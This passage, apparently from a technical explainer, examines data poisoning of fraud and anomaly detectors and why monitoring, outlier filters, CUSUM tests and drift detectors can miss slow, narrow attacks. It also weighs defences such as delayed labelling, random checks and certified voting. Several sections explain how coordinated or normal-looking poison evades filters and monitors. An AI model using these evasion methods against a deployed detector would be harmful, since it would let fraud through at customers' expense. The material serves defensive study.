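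A real plant also reacts to the poison. If a sensor falsely reports that the water is too low, the controller opens a valve, which changes other readings. Recorded data can't show this, so Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, attacked a simulated chemical plant whose controllers responded to the false readings. They point out that these responses can make the poison easier to detect and the attack less effective. Network traffic offers less of this protection because an attacker can add chaff to a link without keeping a physical process in balance.

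## Why monitoring misses a slow, narrow change

A bank can look for signs of poisoning in its detector's accuracy figures, in individual training records, and in changes in the data over time. A slow attack on one narrow kind of payment may not stand out in any of them.

### Recall can stay at exactly 90%

Suppose a large bank has 10,000 frauds a month and its detector catches 9,000. Fifty of the frauds follow one pattern, such as mid-sized transfers to new foreign payees, and the detector catches 45 of those. A thief then poisons the detector until it misses all 50.

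| | Frauds in the records | Caught | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90.00% |
| After, with every fraud labelled correctly | 10,000 | 8,955 | 89.55% |
| After, with the 50 stored as legitimate | 9,950 | 8,955 | 90.00% |

Even with correct labels, the fall is hard to distinguish from chance. If the detector has a 90% chance of catching each fraud, the standard error of the monthly figure is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. A fall of 0.45 points is 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone produces a fall at least that large in about one month in 15.

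In the last row, the bank doesn't know that the 50 transfers were frauds, so it doesn't count them as misses. More data won't help. Over a year, the standard error shrinks to 0.09 points, which would make the fall obvious if the labels were correct, but measured recall would still average 90% because they are wrong.

The bank could calculate recall separately for each kind of fraud. If customers reported 20 of the 50 transfers, overall recall would be 89.8%, which is still unremarkable, but the detector would have caught none of the 20 known frauds of this kind. If nobody reported any, the bank would have no known frauds of this kind from which to calculate recall, and its records would look the same as if thieves had stopped using the method.

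*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes the same problem in general terms. Poisoned data can enter a retraining batch before anyone detects it, and the evidence of the damage is then in the labels the bank would normally use to check the model. The paper concludes that monitoring alone cannot solve this problem.

### Filters that look for outliers

Data sanitization removes suspicious records before the bank fits the model, so it doesn't depend on accuracy figures. Most methods look for outliers. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, describe a typical procedure:

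1. Staff check a small set of records by hand and divide it by label.
2. The filter gives each trusted record an outlier score, such as the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour with the same label.
3. For each label, the operator sets a threshold that most trusted records meet, for example 99% of them.
4. The filter scores the new training records in the same way and removes those above the threshold for their label.

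The filter worked well against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. In a test on spam, adding poisoned emails equal to 20% of the training set raised the classifier's error rate from 11.2% to 19.5% without the filter, but only to 11.4% with it. In a test on distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, the same proportion of poison raised the error rate from 3.7% to 39.1%, and a stricter filter held it to 7.9%.

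The attacker in these tests placed each record where it would do the most damage, usually far from the genuine data. Paudice and colleagues also tried ordinary records with false labels. These did less damage to an unprotected classifier but were much harder to filter out, which made them more dangerous to a system that used the filter.

A fraud that the bank's detector has accepted is wrongly labelled legitimate, and its features are fairly ordinary. A filter that removes the most unusual 1% of payments will probably keep a transfer that the thief designed to fit the customer's habits. Filters also performed poorly in the bank simulation by Paladini and colleagues.

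The procedure depends on the trusted records being clean, because an attacker who can poison them can poison the filter too. In the spam test, the trusted set was as large as the training set, with 200 emails in each. Checking that large a share of its data would be expensive for a bank that labels most payments genuine by default.

### Poisoned records that hide one another

Without trusted records, the operator has to fit the filter to the same data it is meant to clean. Suppose most payments are between €50 and €200, and a filter removes any payment that differs by more than €100 from its fifth-nearest neighbour. It would remove a single payment of €600. But if there are six payments of €600, each has five identical neighbours, so the filter keeps them all.

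Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, used this weakness against five common filters:

| Filter | Records it removes | Why coordinated poison can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Those far from the average of their class | The attacker stays within the limit, and a small share of poison hardly moves the average |
| Slab | Those far from their class average, measured only along the line between the two class averages | Same reason |
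| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Fitting one record in a cluster means fitting them all, so the model has more to gain from it |
| Main directions | Those far from the directions in which the data vary most | The cluster can influence which directions the filter finds |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | The poisoned records are one another's neighbours |

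The attacker added poisoned records equal to 3% of the training data, and each filter then removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. A spam classifier's error rate still rose from 3% to 24%, and a film-review classifier's rose from 12% to 29%. Earlier attacks that did not account for the filters failed.

An attacker can cluster the poisoned records without weakening the attack much. Koh and colleagues proved that against a two-class logistic regression or support vector machine, copies of two distinct records can have the same effect as any more varied set. The proof assumes that the region the filter accepts is fixed and convex (it contains every point between any two of its points).

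A bank would quickly notice an error rate of 24%, so these attacks were conspicuous overall. They show that a filter can miss the poisoned records even when the damage is severe. The attacker also chose features and labels freely, knew the training data and attacked only linear models. The attacks did less damage on two image datasets.

### When a filter removes the wrong records

Filters can also do harm. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. One defence they tested, TRIM, fits a model, keeps the records with the smallest errors, refits the model on those, and repeats. This works if poisoned records fit the model worse than genuine ones do.

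In one study, the attacker knew the model and the training data but not which defence the operator used. The attacker balanced damage against the risk of detection by keeping poisoned records close to the predictions of a clean model. In one artificial example, a defence called TRIM removed several genuine records and none of the poisoned ones, and its predictions were worse than those of an unprotected model. On real data, TRIM and two other defences, Huber regression and SEVER, mostly did more harm than good against the stealthiest attacks.

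Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a different filter, BayesClean. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each record a predicted value μ and a variance:

σ² = noise in the data + uncertainty about the model

BayesClean keeps a record if its actual value is within a certain number of σ of μ. It rejects distant records and flags borderline ones for inspection, though it rejected both in the experiments. Poisoned records that don't match the genuine data increase the estimated noise, which widens the range of accepted values.

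Suppose the model predicts an interest rate of 10%, σ is 1 percentage point, and the filter accepts rates within 2σ of the prediction. The filter then keeps loans with rates between 8% and 12%. If poisoned records double σ, it keeps loans with rates between 6% and 14%. The wider range keeps more genuine loans when the model's predictions have shifted, but it can also let in more poisoned records.

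Unlike TRIM, BayesClean doesn't need an estimate of how many records to remove. In an artificial example, TRIM was given the correct number but began to miss poisoned records when they made up about 24% of the data. BayesClean still removed them at 30%. On real data, BayesClean did better than most other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, and was competitive at lower levels.

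Attackers could reach such shares by compromising many identical sensors. The thief in the bank simulation supplied only about 0.01% to 0.04% of the data, so BayesClean's main advantage would not apply to a bank-wide model. The training data for a single customer's model could contain enough poison, but the experiments didn't include fraud detectors.

### Adding up small changes

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test looks at a series of readings instead of individual records. It adds up small deviations until the total is too large to be a likely result of chance. For a figure x that should average μ₀, the test for an increase is

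S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k)

The sum starts at zero, and the test raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k offsets ordinary variation. The sum can't fall below zero, so a run of low readings can't hide a later increase.

Suppose the bank in the recall example labels every fraud correctly. Let x be the number of standard errors by which recall is below 90%, so that μ₀ is zero, and let k = 0.5 and h = 4. The attack begins in month 3.

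| Month | Recall | Shortfall x | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.94% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 90.18% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 89.46% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 89.73% | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 89.52% | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 89.37% | 2.1 | 4.4 |

The test raises an alarm in month 6, although no single month is as much as 2.5 standard errors below normal. If the bank had stored the 50 frauds as legitimate, the shortfall would have averaged zero, so the attack would have added nothing to the sum.

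Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but delays detection. If the monthly readings are independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about once in 340 months and detects a lasting fall of 1.5 standard errors after about five months on average. A threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about once in 940 months but takes about six months to detect the same fall. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. With a threshold of 4, a lasting fall of a quarter of a standard error would go unnoticed for more than six years on average.

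A narrow attack makes this compromise harder because the bank doesn't know which kind of payment to watch. If it ran the test on each of 340 kinds, it would get about one false alarm a month overall. It could raise the threshold for all of them, but then it would take longer to notice a real attack.

### A baseline that moves with the attack

Many checks compare a new model with the one it replaces. In the averaging classifier described earlier, three rounds of accepted fraud moved the decision boundary from €500 to €520, €537 and €552. If the bank investigates any move of more than €25, this check triggers no investigation, because the moves are about €20, €17 and €15. Comparing each model with the original would trigger one at the second update, when the total move reaches €37.

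A CUSUM test has the same weakness if the operator recalculates μ₀ from recent data at every retraining, because each poisoned batch then becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Keeping the original baseline forever isn't practical either, because legitimate changes also add up. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OWAD, a system that renews its reference data in each round. OWAD compares the model's scores on old and new records and selects the records that best explain any difference. An analyst labels the new records in that selection, and OWAD uses the normal ones to update both the model and the reference data. This prevents gradual poisoning only if the analyst recognises the poisoned records. Han and colleagues left OWAD's resistance to attacks and wrong labels for future work.

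### When the poison has normal-sized errors

A test with a clean baseline can still miss poisoning if it measures the wrong thing. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tried a CUSUM test on data for world models, which predict how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions. The attacker altered up to 10% of the 5,000 recorded steps that the operator used to update the model. For each step, the test measured the distance between the recorded outcome and a clean reference model's prediction.

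In a simulated pushing task, the test recognised crude poisoning fairly well, with an AUC of 0.864, where 1 means it ranks all poisoned data above all clean data and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the attacker made the altered outcomes differ from the model's predictions by about its usual error, the AUC fell to 0.509. In a simulated walking task it was 0.520, and a threshold that flagged 10% of clean data flagged only 10% of poisoned data.

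The test added up the sizes of the errors but ignored their directions. The attacker kept the sizes normal and chose directions that would mislead the model, so the test had hardly any excess to add up. Keeping the sizes normal also limited the damage, and the agent's average reward fell by 8% in the pushing task and 11% in the walking task.

TRIM didn't help here either, and the attack did even more damage when the operator used it. Hu and colleagues suspect the poison caused TRIM to remove clean records. They didn't adapt any of the defences to this attack, and their attacker knew the model completely and could edit stored data. A better-designed test might therefore do well against a weaker attacker.

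### Attacking a classifier and its drift detector together

A second monitor can make an attack harder if it uses different criteria from the main detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studied a system in which one model classifies programs as harmful or benign and another looks for programs unlike the training data. Analysts inspect the 500 programs that have drifted furthest from that data. Malware therefore has to look benign to the classifier and stay out of the top 500.

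In this backdoor attack, the attacker made small additions to benign programs and got these programs into the training data with their correct labels. The attacker wanted the classifier to treat the additions as a sign of a benign program, so that malware with the same additions would pass. The poisoned programs entered in one batch, so the experiment didn't test gradual poisoning.

Adding more poison usually helps an attacker against a classifier alone, but Yang and colleagues found that it could lower the attack's overall success rate against a classifier combined with a drift detector. One of the drift detectors, CADE, uses an autoencoder to place similar programs close together and measures how far a new program lies from the centre of each class. The autoencoder also has to reconstruct every program accurately. As the number of poisoned programs grew, there was too little room near the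 benign centre to keep them distinct, so the autoencoder learned to place programs with the attacker's additions further out. Malware with those additions then appeared to have drifted.

The result depends on how the monitor measures drift. Another drift detector, Transcendent, measured the distance from a decision boundary. CADE flags a program as drifted if it is far from both the benign centre and the boundary, but Transcendent may not. In the evasion tests, the attacker designed changes to malware using a surrogate of either the classifier or the autoencoder. Against Transcendent, large changes designed with the surrogate classifier could succeed more often than those designed with the surrogate autoencoder. Against CADE, the success rate of the classifier-based changes fell faster as the changes grew.

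Drift monitoring can also give the attacker a way into the training data. The operator in this study retrained both models on the programs that had drifted furthest, a common way to keep up with new malware. The analysts labelled these programs correctly, but clean-label poisoning works even when the labels are correct.

### Hostile drift and concept drift

Even when a test detects a change, the operator has to find out whether an attacker caused it. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data (2018)* defines adversarial drift as a change aimed at the malicious class of records. It criticises most drift tests for treating drift as unrelated to the classifier in use. When an attacker poisons a detector gradually, the drift depends on the classifier, because the current version must accept each record. An unusual number of new records just inside the decision boundary might therefore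 be a warning sign, but honest customers whose spending is growing would produce the same pattern.

Legitimate changes can also be very large. Han and colleagues tested OWAD on computer logs from a Chinese power company. On one device, the anomaly detector raised 45 false alarms in the first week and 1,027 in the ninth, because the number of users and their file transfers had changed greatly. On another, false alarms rose from 68 to 3,071 after a system update changed the order in which programs started. A small hostile change during those weeks would have been very hard to detect, and a rule that stops updates when false alarms rise would probably have frozen both detectors.

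Han and colleagues argue that a detector trained only on normal data can't distinguish normal drift from real anomalies without labels, since both look different from the old data. They therefore had a person check a small selection of the data. On one device, an operator took about half an hour to label and explain roughly 200 log entries.

An attacker can also manipulate the drift test. According to *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining (2020)*, poisoned records can cause a false drift alarm when nothing else is changing, which may lead the operator to update a model that was working well. During a real change, isolated bad records hinder or exaggerate the model's adaptation, while a set that forms a consistent false pattern can misdirect or prevent it.

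*Online AutoML (2026)* ran experiments on a network of connected devices and found little relation between drift alarms and poison. It used EDDM, a test that raises an alarm when a classifier's errors come closer together. When the attacker reversed labels, no alarm coincided with a poisoned record. When the attacker added noise, alarms occasionally did, such as one of 24 in one setting. This comparison is strict, because poison may set off an alarm some time after the poisoned record. But an operator who checked only the records that set off the alarms would have found almost none of the poison.

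Researchers have the same difficulty in their experiments. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divided their data at random instead of by date, because otherwise they couldn't have told whether an attack or a natural change had made the model worse. A bank can't do this because it has to judge payments as they arrive. To find out whether a customer's new habit is real, it has to ask the customer or use other evidence from outside the payment record.

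### When a statistical test can detect poisoning

An operator with clean data for comparison can detect some poisoning. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Conformal Separability Test, which compares a model trained on trusted data with one trained on suspect data.

The test uses conformal prediction, a method that lists all plausible labels for a record instead of choosing one. Each possible label gets a p-value, roughly the share of reference examples that fit the model no better than the record would with that label. The prediction set contains every label with a p-value above a threshold ε. If the data are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε.

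The test flags a record if the two models' prediction sets have no label in common. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the models give these p-values for one payment:

| Label | Trusted model | Suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Genuine | 0.02 | 0.70 |

The trusted model's set contains only "fraud" and the suspect model's set contains only "genuine", so the test flags the payment. If the suspect model gave "fraud" a p-value of 0.20, both sets would contain "fraud" and the payment would pass.

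Esfandiari and colleagues proved that two independent, exchangeable datasets produce label sets that share no label in at most 1 − (1 − ε)² of cases, or 9.75% when ε is 0.05. They call an attack effective if it makes the trusted model reject the attacker's label while the suspect model accepts only that label. An effective attack therefore always leaves the two sets with no shared label, which should otherwise be rare.

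Tests of the method used images with a small patch added as a backdoor trigger. The table gives results for ε = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and GTSRB, a set of traffic sign images.

| Data | Share of training images poisoned | Attack success | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
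| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0% |

The test missed few images when the attack was highly reliable. But with the smallest amount of poison on CIFAR-10, the attack still worked 69% of the time and the test missed almost half of the poisoned images. The test did well against Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack described earlier, which uses correct labels and no trigger. That attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials, and the test missed 9% of the attacked images and flagged 3% of clean ones.

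A bank would struggle to meet the assumptions. It would need training data it knew to be clean, and concept drift means payments from different months aren't exchangeable. A legitimate change in behaviour could make an old trusted model disagree with a new one. The formal definition also covers attackers who alter existing records, whereas a thief adds new ones.

The definition of an effective attack also excludes some changes that would help a thief. If a bank flags payments with a fraud score above 0.50, poisoning that lowers a payment's score from 0.55 to 0.49 is enough to let it through. Both models may still rate "fraud" and "genuine" as plausible for that payment, in which case the test detects nothing.

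## Defences and what they cost

Monitoring can miss a slow, narrow change, so a bank also needs to limit the damage from poisoned records it hasn't found. ANTIDOTE, BayesClean, the conformal test and the rule that stops updates when false alarms rise all help under some conditions. A bank can also control which labels it trusts, how it trains the detector and when it deploys a new model. Most of these measures also make the detector slower to learn legitimate changes.

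### Waiting longer before trusting a label

A bank can wait longer before it counts an undisputed payment as genuine. This gives customers more time to complain and lengthens each round of a gradual attack. Suppose the bank in the simulation by Paladini and colleagues retrained on days 14, 28 and 42 of a two-month attack. All three new models would learn from the thief's accepted frauds if the bank didn't wait, but with a 30-day wait only the last model would, and only from frauds in the first 12 days.

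Waiting for complaints does not protect the customer's history, which an accepted fraud changes immediately. It also does not help if nobody ever complains, as with a mule account.

A longer wait also means the detector trains on older data, which makes its alerts less precise. The bank can limit this loss of precision by training on confirmed frauds at once and holding back only the payments that it labels genuine by default, so the detector still learns about new frauds quickly. But if customers adopt a new way to pay, the only recent examples of it in the training data will be frauds, so the detector may flag many honest customers until the wait is over.

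### Checking a random sample

If investigators also check some passed payments at random, they can find frauds that the detector has stopped flagging. Suppose a fraud pattern makes up a share p of the passed payments. The chance that n random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small.

| Share of passed payments, p | Checks needed | Time at 100 checks a day | Time at 10 checks a day |
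|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 3 days | 30 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 days | 10 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10 months | 8 years |

A fraud pattern that makes up 0.01% of payments would amount to 20 payments a day in a system that handles 200,000. The investigators in the card studies could check 100 cards a day. If they spent all their time on random checks, about 6,000 of these frauds would pass before they had a 95% chance of seeing at least one. One fraud may not look like part of a pattern, and a 95% chance of seeing at least three takes about 63,000 checks (6.3/p, where p is the pattern's share of payments).

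Random checks are more practical at a small bank. The last two months of data in the bank simulation held about 170,000 transfers, and the detectors accepted 55 to 114 frauds from a thief with limited knowledge. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these frauds, staff would have needed to check between 4,400 and 9,000 transfers, or roughly 75 to 150 a day. That is a lot of extra work, since these detectors already raised 130 to 300 false alarms a day. The checks would also leave most of the poison in place, because checking 5% of the transfers finds only about 5% of the frauds.

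The bank can improve its chances of finding the frauds by checking some groups of payments more often. Suppose the frauds make up 0.01% of all payments but all belong to a group that makes up 1% of payments, such as first transfers to foreign accounts. They then make up 1% of that group, and 300 checks within it will probably find at least one. Payments with scores just below the alarm threshold are also worth checking, because accepted frauds with high scores shift a logistic regression the most. A thief who knows which groups the bank favours can avoid them, so some checks should still be drawn at random from all payments.

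Random checks, in which the bank calls customers to confirm payments, don't slow the detector's adaptation, because a confirmed label lets the bank trust new honest behaviour sooner. They do take staff time, mostly on calls to customers who made the payment themselves. The checks can't detect clean-label poisoning, because the attacker can truthfully confirm each purchase.

### Correcting labels and restoring an older model

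Once a customer confirms a fraud, the bank can correct its label, look for related payments to the same account, remove them all from the customers' histories and retrain the detector. If the bank records which payments each model was trained on, it can also identify the affected models and go back to an unaffected one while staff test the corrected model. For example, if the detector accepted the earliest known fraud on 3 March and the bank waits seven days before trusting a label, no model from before 10 March was trained on that fraud.

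Earlier frauds may have gone unreported, so the restored model could still be poisoned. It will also lack everything the detector has learned since, including how to recognise new frauds. The bank confirms frauds every day, so if it restored an old model after each one, the detector would keep losing what it had learned. Staff therefore have to judge whether a fraud is part of an attack on the detector. Correcting labels also affects honest customers. In the averaging example, it moved the boundary down to about €400, so the detector would flag honest payments between €400 and €500 that it used to pass.

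In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of training labels that would have to change to reverse a linear classifier's prediction for one case. In a set of several thousand handwritten digits, changing two labels was enough to change the prediction for one image from 0 to 4. If investigators suspected that the prediction for a payment was wrong and had a list of such labels, they could check them by hand.

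Finding the exact minimum number of label changes is NP-complete, which makes it impractical for large data sets. Gupta and colleagues therefore calculate a lower and an upper limit. For the lower limit, they divide the data into small parts, solve the problem for each part and add up the results. Their definition requires the classifier to fit every label after the changes, which is unrealistic for fraud data because genuine and fraudulent payments overlap. It also counts changes to existing labels, whereas a thief adds new records.

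### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence that prepares the detector for a thief who imitates the customer. Such a thief can copy the customer's usual amounts and times, but normally has to send the money to a new account from an unfamiliar connection. The bank creates artificial frauds with this combination every time it retrains:

1. It trains the detector as usual and includes any artificial frauds from earlier rounds.
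2. It picks random genuine transfers since the last retraining and copies their amounts and times. It changes details such as the receiving account, its country and the internet connection, recalculates the history features and runs the results through the detector.
3. It discards the artificial frauds that the detector flags. Those that pass replace the original transfers in the training data, with the label "fraud".
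4. It trains the detector again on the new data.

In one example, the bank turns a genuine €3,100 transfer within Italy into a fraudulent one with the same amount and time, but sent to a Spanish account through a different network. The bank also simulates repeated thefts by creating more frauds against the same customers, some of which reuse the earlier receiving account or connection.

The table shows how this changed the amount stolen when the detector was retrained every two weeks, averaged over the thief's three strategies. The last column is for a thief who knows nothing about the detector.

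| Detector | No knowledge | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge | Victims protected, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −99% | −100% | −76% | 71%, 99% |
| Random forest | −93% | −83% | −70% | 89%, 99% |
| Support vector machine | −91% | −86% | −73% | 61%, 97% |
| Logistic regression | −75% | −72% | −56% | 63%, 90% |
| Neural network | −57% | −65% | −35% | 59%, 81% |
| Active learning | −6% | −56% | −24% | 85%, 87% |

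For individual strategies, thefts by a thief with full knowledge fell by 18% to 84%. The detectors still never caught this thief, but fewer profitable transfers passed the thief's own tests. When the thief had limited knowledge, thefts fell by 45% to 100% for every detector except active learning, where the change ranged from a 71% fall to a 32% rise, possibly because half of that system is an unsupervised network, which can't learn from the label "fraud".

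Paladini and colleagues also tested two filters that remove outliers from the training data. Neither gave a consistent benefit, because the thief's transfers were not outliers. When the thief had no knowledge, the effect on thefts ranged from a 19% fall to a 46% rise, depending on the detector and filter. Standard adversarial training did no better on the neural network, the only detector they tried it on. This method slightly alters training records to increase the model's error, then trains the model to classify the altered records correctly. It changes the calculated features directly, so its examples may look quite different from a real series of transfers.

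The filters had no consistent effect, so their results also show roughly how much the totals can vary by chance. The 6% reduction for active learning could easily be due to chance, but the reductions of more than 90% for three detectors are much too large for that.

The results may still be too favourable. The researchers chose how many artificial frauds to use by testing different amounts on transfers from their own simulated attacks, but a real bank would have to choose before seeing the attack. The thief with limited knowledge also seems to have used a surrogate trained without artificial frauds. A thief who had read the paper could add them to the surrogate and might then choose transfers more successfully.

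False alarms rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. A bank with 130 false alarms a day would have 17 to 108 more. These would affect honest customers who change their habits, since a payment to a new landlord from a new phone looks much like an artificial fraud. The method also removes the original genuine transfers from the training data, which leaves fewer examples of honest behaviour.

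### Why later frauds are harder to block

The artificial frauds mainly help the detectors catch the thief's first transfers. When the thief had limited knowledge, half of the frauds the detectors caught were now caught within the first two to five days, while several detectors had previously taken ten days or more. Because the bank blocked most of the victims' accounts before the thief could raise the sums, far fewer frauds entered the training data. When the thief had no knowledge, the number of frauds entering the data fell by 57% for active learning and by 97% for XGBoost.

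Once a thief's first transfer passes, later ones pass much more easily, because the customer's history now includes the receiving account. The thief then steals larger sums each round, but the detector can't learn this pattern from the artificial frauds, because they keep the amounts of ordinary transfers. Against the support vector machine, the greedy thief with no knowledge stole 91% less in total, but the thefts grew by an average of 204% a week, compared with 105% without the defence. The 204% figure is not very reliable, because only a few accounts were left by then. Paladini and colleagues suggest creating artificial frauds with increasing amounts.

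The defence also assumes that the training data were clean before the attack. Its artificial frauds imitate thieves who use their own devices, so it might miss malicious software that redirects a transfer during the customer's session. It might also miss a thief who sends the money to an account that the customer already pays.

### Models that vote

The artificial frauds worked in tests, but they are not guaranteed to work against a different attack. A certified defence does give a guarantee. For each verdict, it calculates a number of poisoned records that cannot change that verdict, whatever the records contain. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this by dividing the training data into k separate groups, using a fixed formula that assigns each record based only on its own content. The bank trains one model on each group, and the models vote on every new payment.

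A poisoned record enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning label has v₁ votes and the other has v₂, the verdict is safe against

(v₁ − v₂) / 2

poisoned records, rounded down. Suppose 18 of 25 models vote "fraud" and 7 vote "genuine". The difference is 11, so five poisoned records can't change the verdict. Even if each one reversed a vote, the result would still be 13 to 12. Six might be enough, but only if each of them entered a different group and reversed that model's vote.

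More groups allow larger guarantees but leave each model with less data to learn from. The table shows how many added or deleted training images Levine and Feizi's method could withstand for at least half of the test images.

| Data | Training images | Groups | Poisoned images withstood | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 96% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89% |
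| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 56% |

Digits are easy to learn, so a model trained on only 50 examples was still right 77% of the time. On CIFAR-10, using 250 groups instead of 50 made the models so much less accurate that the guarantee shrank too.

A variant for attackers who can only change labels withstood 392 false labels on CIFAR-10 with 89% accuracy. Each of its models learns from all the images but uses only its own group's labels. The guarantee does not cover a thief who adds new payments.

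Fraud data is much harder to split than these images because it contains so few frauds. Suppose a bank has 100,000 payments, including 20 frauds of one kind, and splits them into 50 groups. On average, only about 17 groups contain any of the 20. The models trained on the other 33 have never seen this kind of fraud and will probably vote "genuine", so it passes even without an attack, and the guarantee applies to a wrong verdict.

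*RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned images in unbalanced data, reports results for this method with 50 groups and nine false labels. The share of CIFAR-10 images with a correct and guaranteed verdict fell from 56% on balanced data to 27% at an imbalance of 10 to 1 and 15% at 200 to 1. Payment data with a fraud rate of 0.2% is even more unbalanced, with about 500 genuine payments for each fraud.

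In the bank simulation, a guarantee against 100 accepted frauds would require at least 201 models, all voting the same way. If the bank divided the whole data set among them, each model would have about 2,400 transfers, only 24 of them frauds. That might be enough to recognise the most common frauds, but probably not the rare ones that a thief would choose.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the method by letting the groups overlap. It splits the data into smaller parts and uses each part to train several models, so each model still gets the same amount of data on average. According to Wang and colleagues, both the original method and this one are already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that their conjecture about poisoning is correct and the models learn as efficiently as possible.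 If so, a better way of voting would not help much with rare frauds.

### Votes by models from different weeks

Wang and Feizi divide the data by date instead. The bank trains a new model for each period and lets the most recent ones vote. An attacker can't backdate a payment, so an attack can affect only the models trained on data from when it was active. Suppose 13 weekly models vote and all currently flag a certain fraud. A six-week attack can change at most six votes, however many records it poisons, but a seven-week attack could change a majority.

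Wang and Feizi tested this by having models sort about 192,000 news headlines from 71 months into categories. When the latest 24 monthly models voted, a sizeable share of the verdicts was safe from any attack lasting up to six to nine months. A long enough attack defeats the method, and a two-month attack like the ones on the simulated bank could outlast the protection from a vote of 13 weekly models.

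The vote also delays learning from unpoisoned data by just as long. When a new kind of fraud appears, seven weeks pass before most of the 13 models have trained on any examples of it. This delay matters more when the data change quickly. When Wang and Feizi trained a single model on the latest 12 months of headlines instead of the latest month, its accuracy on world news dropped from 59% to 26%, but its accuracy on travel news rose from 52% to 62%.

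### A small shift in every batch

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) proved that some attacks defeat a whole class of defences. They studied models that learn from one batch of data after another and are penalised for moving too far from the previous model. A stronger penalty makes the model harder to poison, but also slower to learn.

Their proof uses a model that estimates a single number. Each update keeps a share c of the old estimate and takes the rest from the new batch. If the attacker shifts every batch by Δ and the first estimate is correct, the average error after T updates is

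Δ(1 − cᵀ)

Suppose a model estimates a customer's typical payment at €100, and an attacker raises the average of every batch by €20. If the model keeps 90% of its old estimate at each update, the error is €13 after ten updates and €19.90 after 50. If it keeps 99%, the error is €7.90 after 50 updates but reaches €19.87 after 500. A real €20 increase in the customer's spending would change the estimate at the same speed, and because the batches look the same, no penalty on changing the estimate can block the attack and let the real increase through.

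Hu and Duan distinguish attacks by how many batches they affect and whether they shift the data or only add noise:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Shifts a constant share of all batches, even slightly | No penalty can guarantee that the error disappears |
| Adds ever larger noise, without a shift, to a constant share of batches | No penalty can guarantee that the error disappears |
| Poisons a fixed number of batches, by any amount | A check on consecutive updates works |
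| Adds limited noise, without a shift, to any number of batches | A better choice of penalty speeds up learning |

Their check for the third case compares the two latest updates in a way that cancels the influence of earlier ones. If the resulting score is far above its recent average, the system discards both updates, since it can't identify which one was poisoned. The remaining error is at most proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned batches and T the total number. This bound shrinks over time if K is fixed, but grows until it is useless if the attacker always poisons a tenth of the batches. The proof also assumes that the model is linear, that the attacker falsifies labels but leaves features unaltered, and that the underlying relationship between features and labels never changes.

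In their main tests of the check, the researchers poisoned 10 out of 100 batches of images. The check found every attack, even on a data set where accuracy had hardly changed. For comparison, they tested a replay-buffer method without any check. It withstood these occasional attacks better than a model with an ordinary penalty, but did much worse when the attacker frequently added noise to the batches.

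A thief who gets some fraud accepted every week belongs in the first row of the table. The check might miss this attack entirely, because slowly rising scores also raise the average it compares them with. With weekly updates, each false alarm also loses two weeks of learning, and a sudden change in legitimate behaviour, such as at the start of the holidays, could cause several false alarms in a row.

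For a bank, the result is less discouraging than it sounds, because a thief with 0.04% of the data can shift the average of a batch only slightly, and the error in the example never exceeds that shift. But the theory measures general damage, so it doesn't show how much such a thief could change how the detector classifies one rare kind of payment. It also covers only defences that adjust the penalty, and not those that use information from outside the batch, such as phoning the customer.

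### Testing a new model before release

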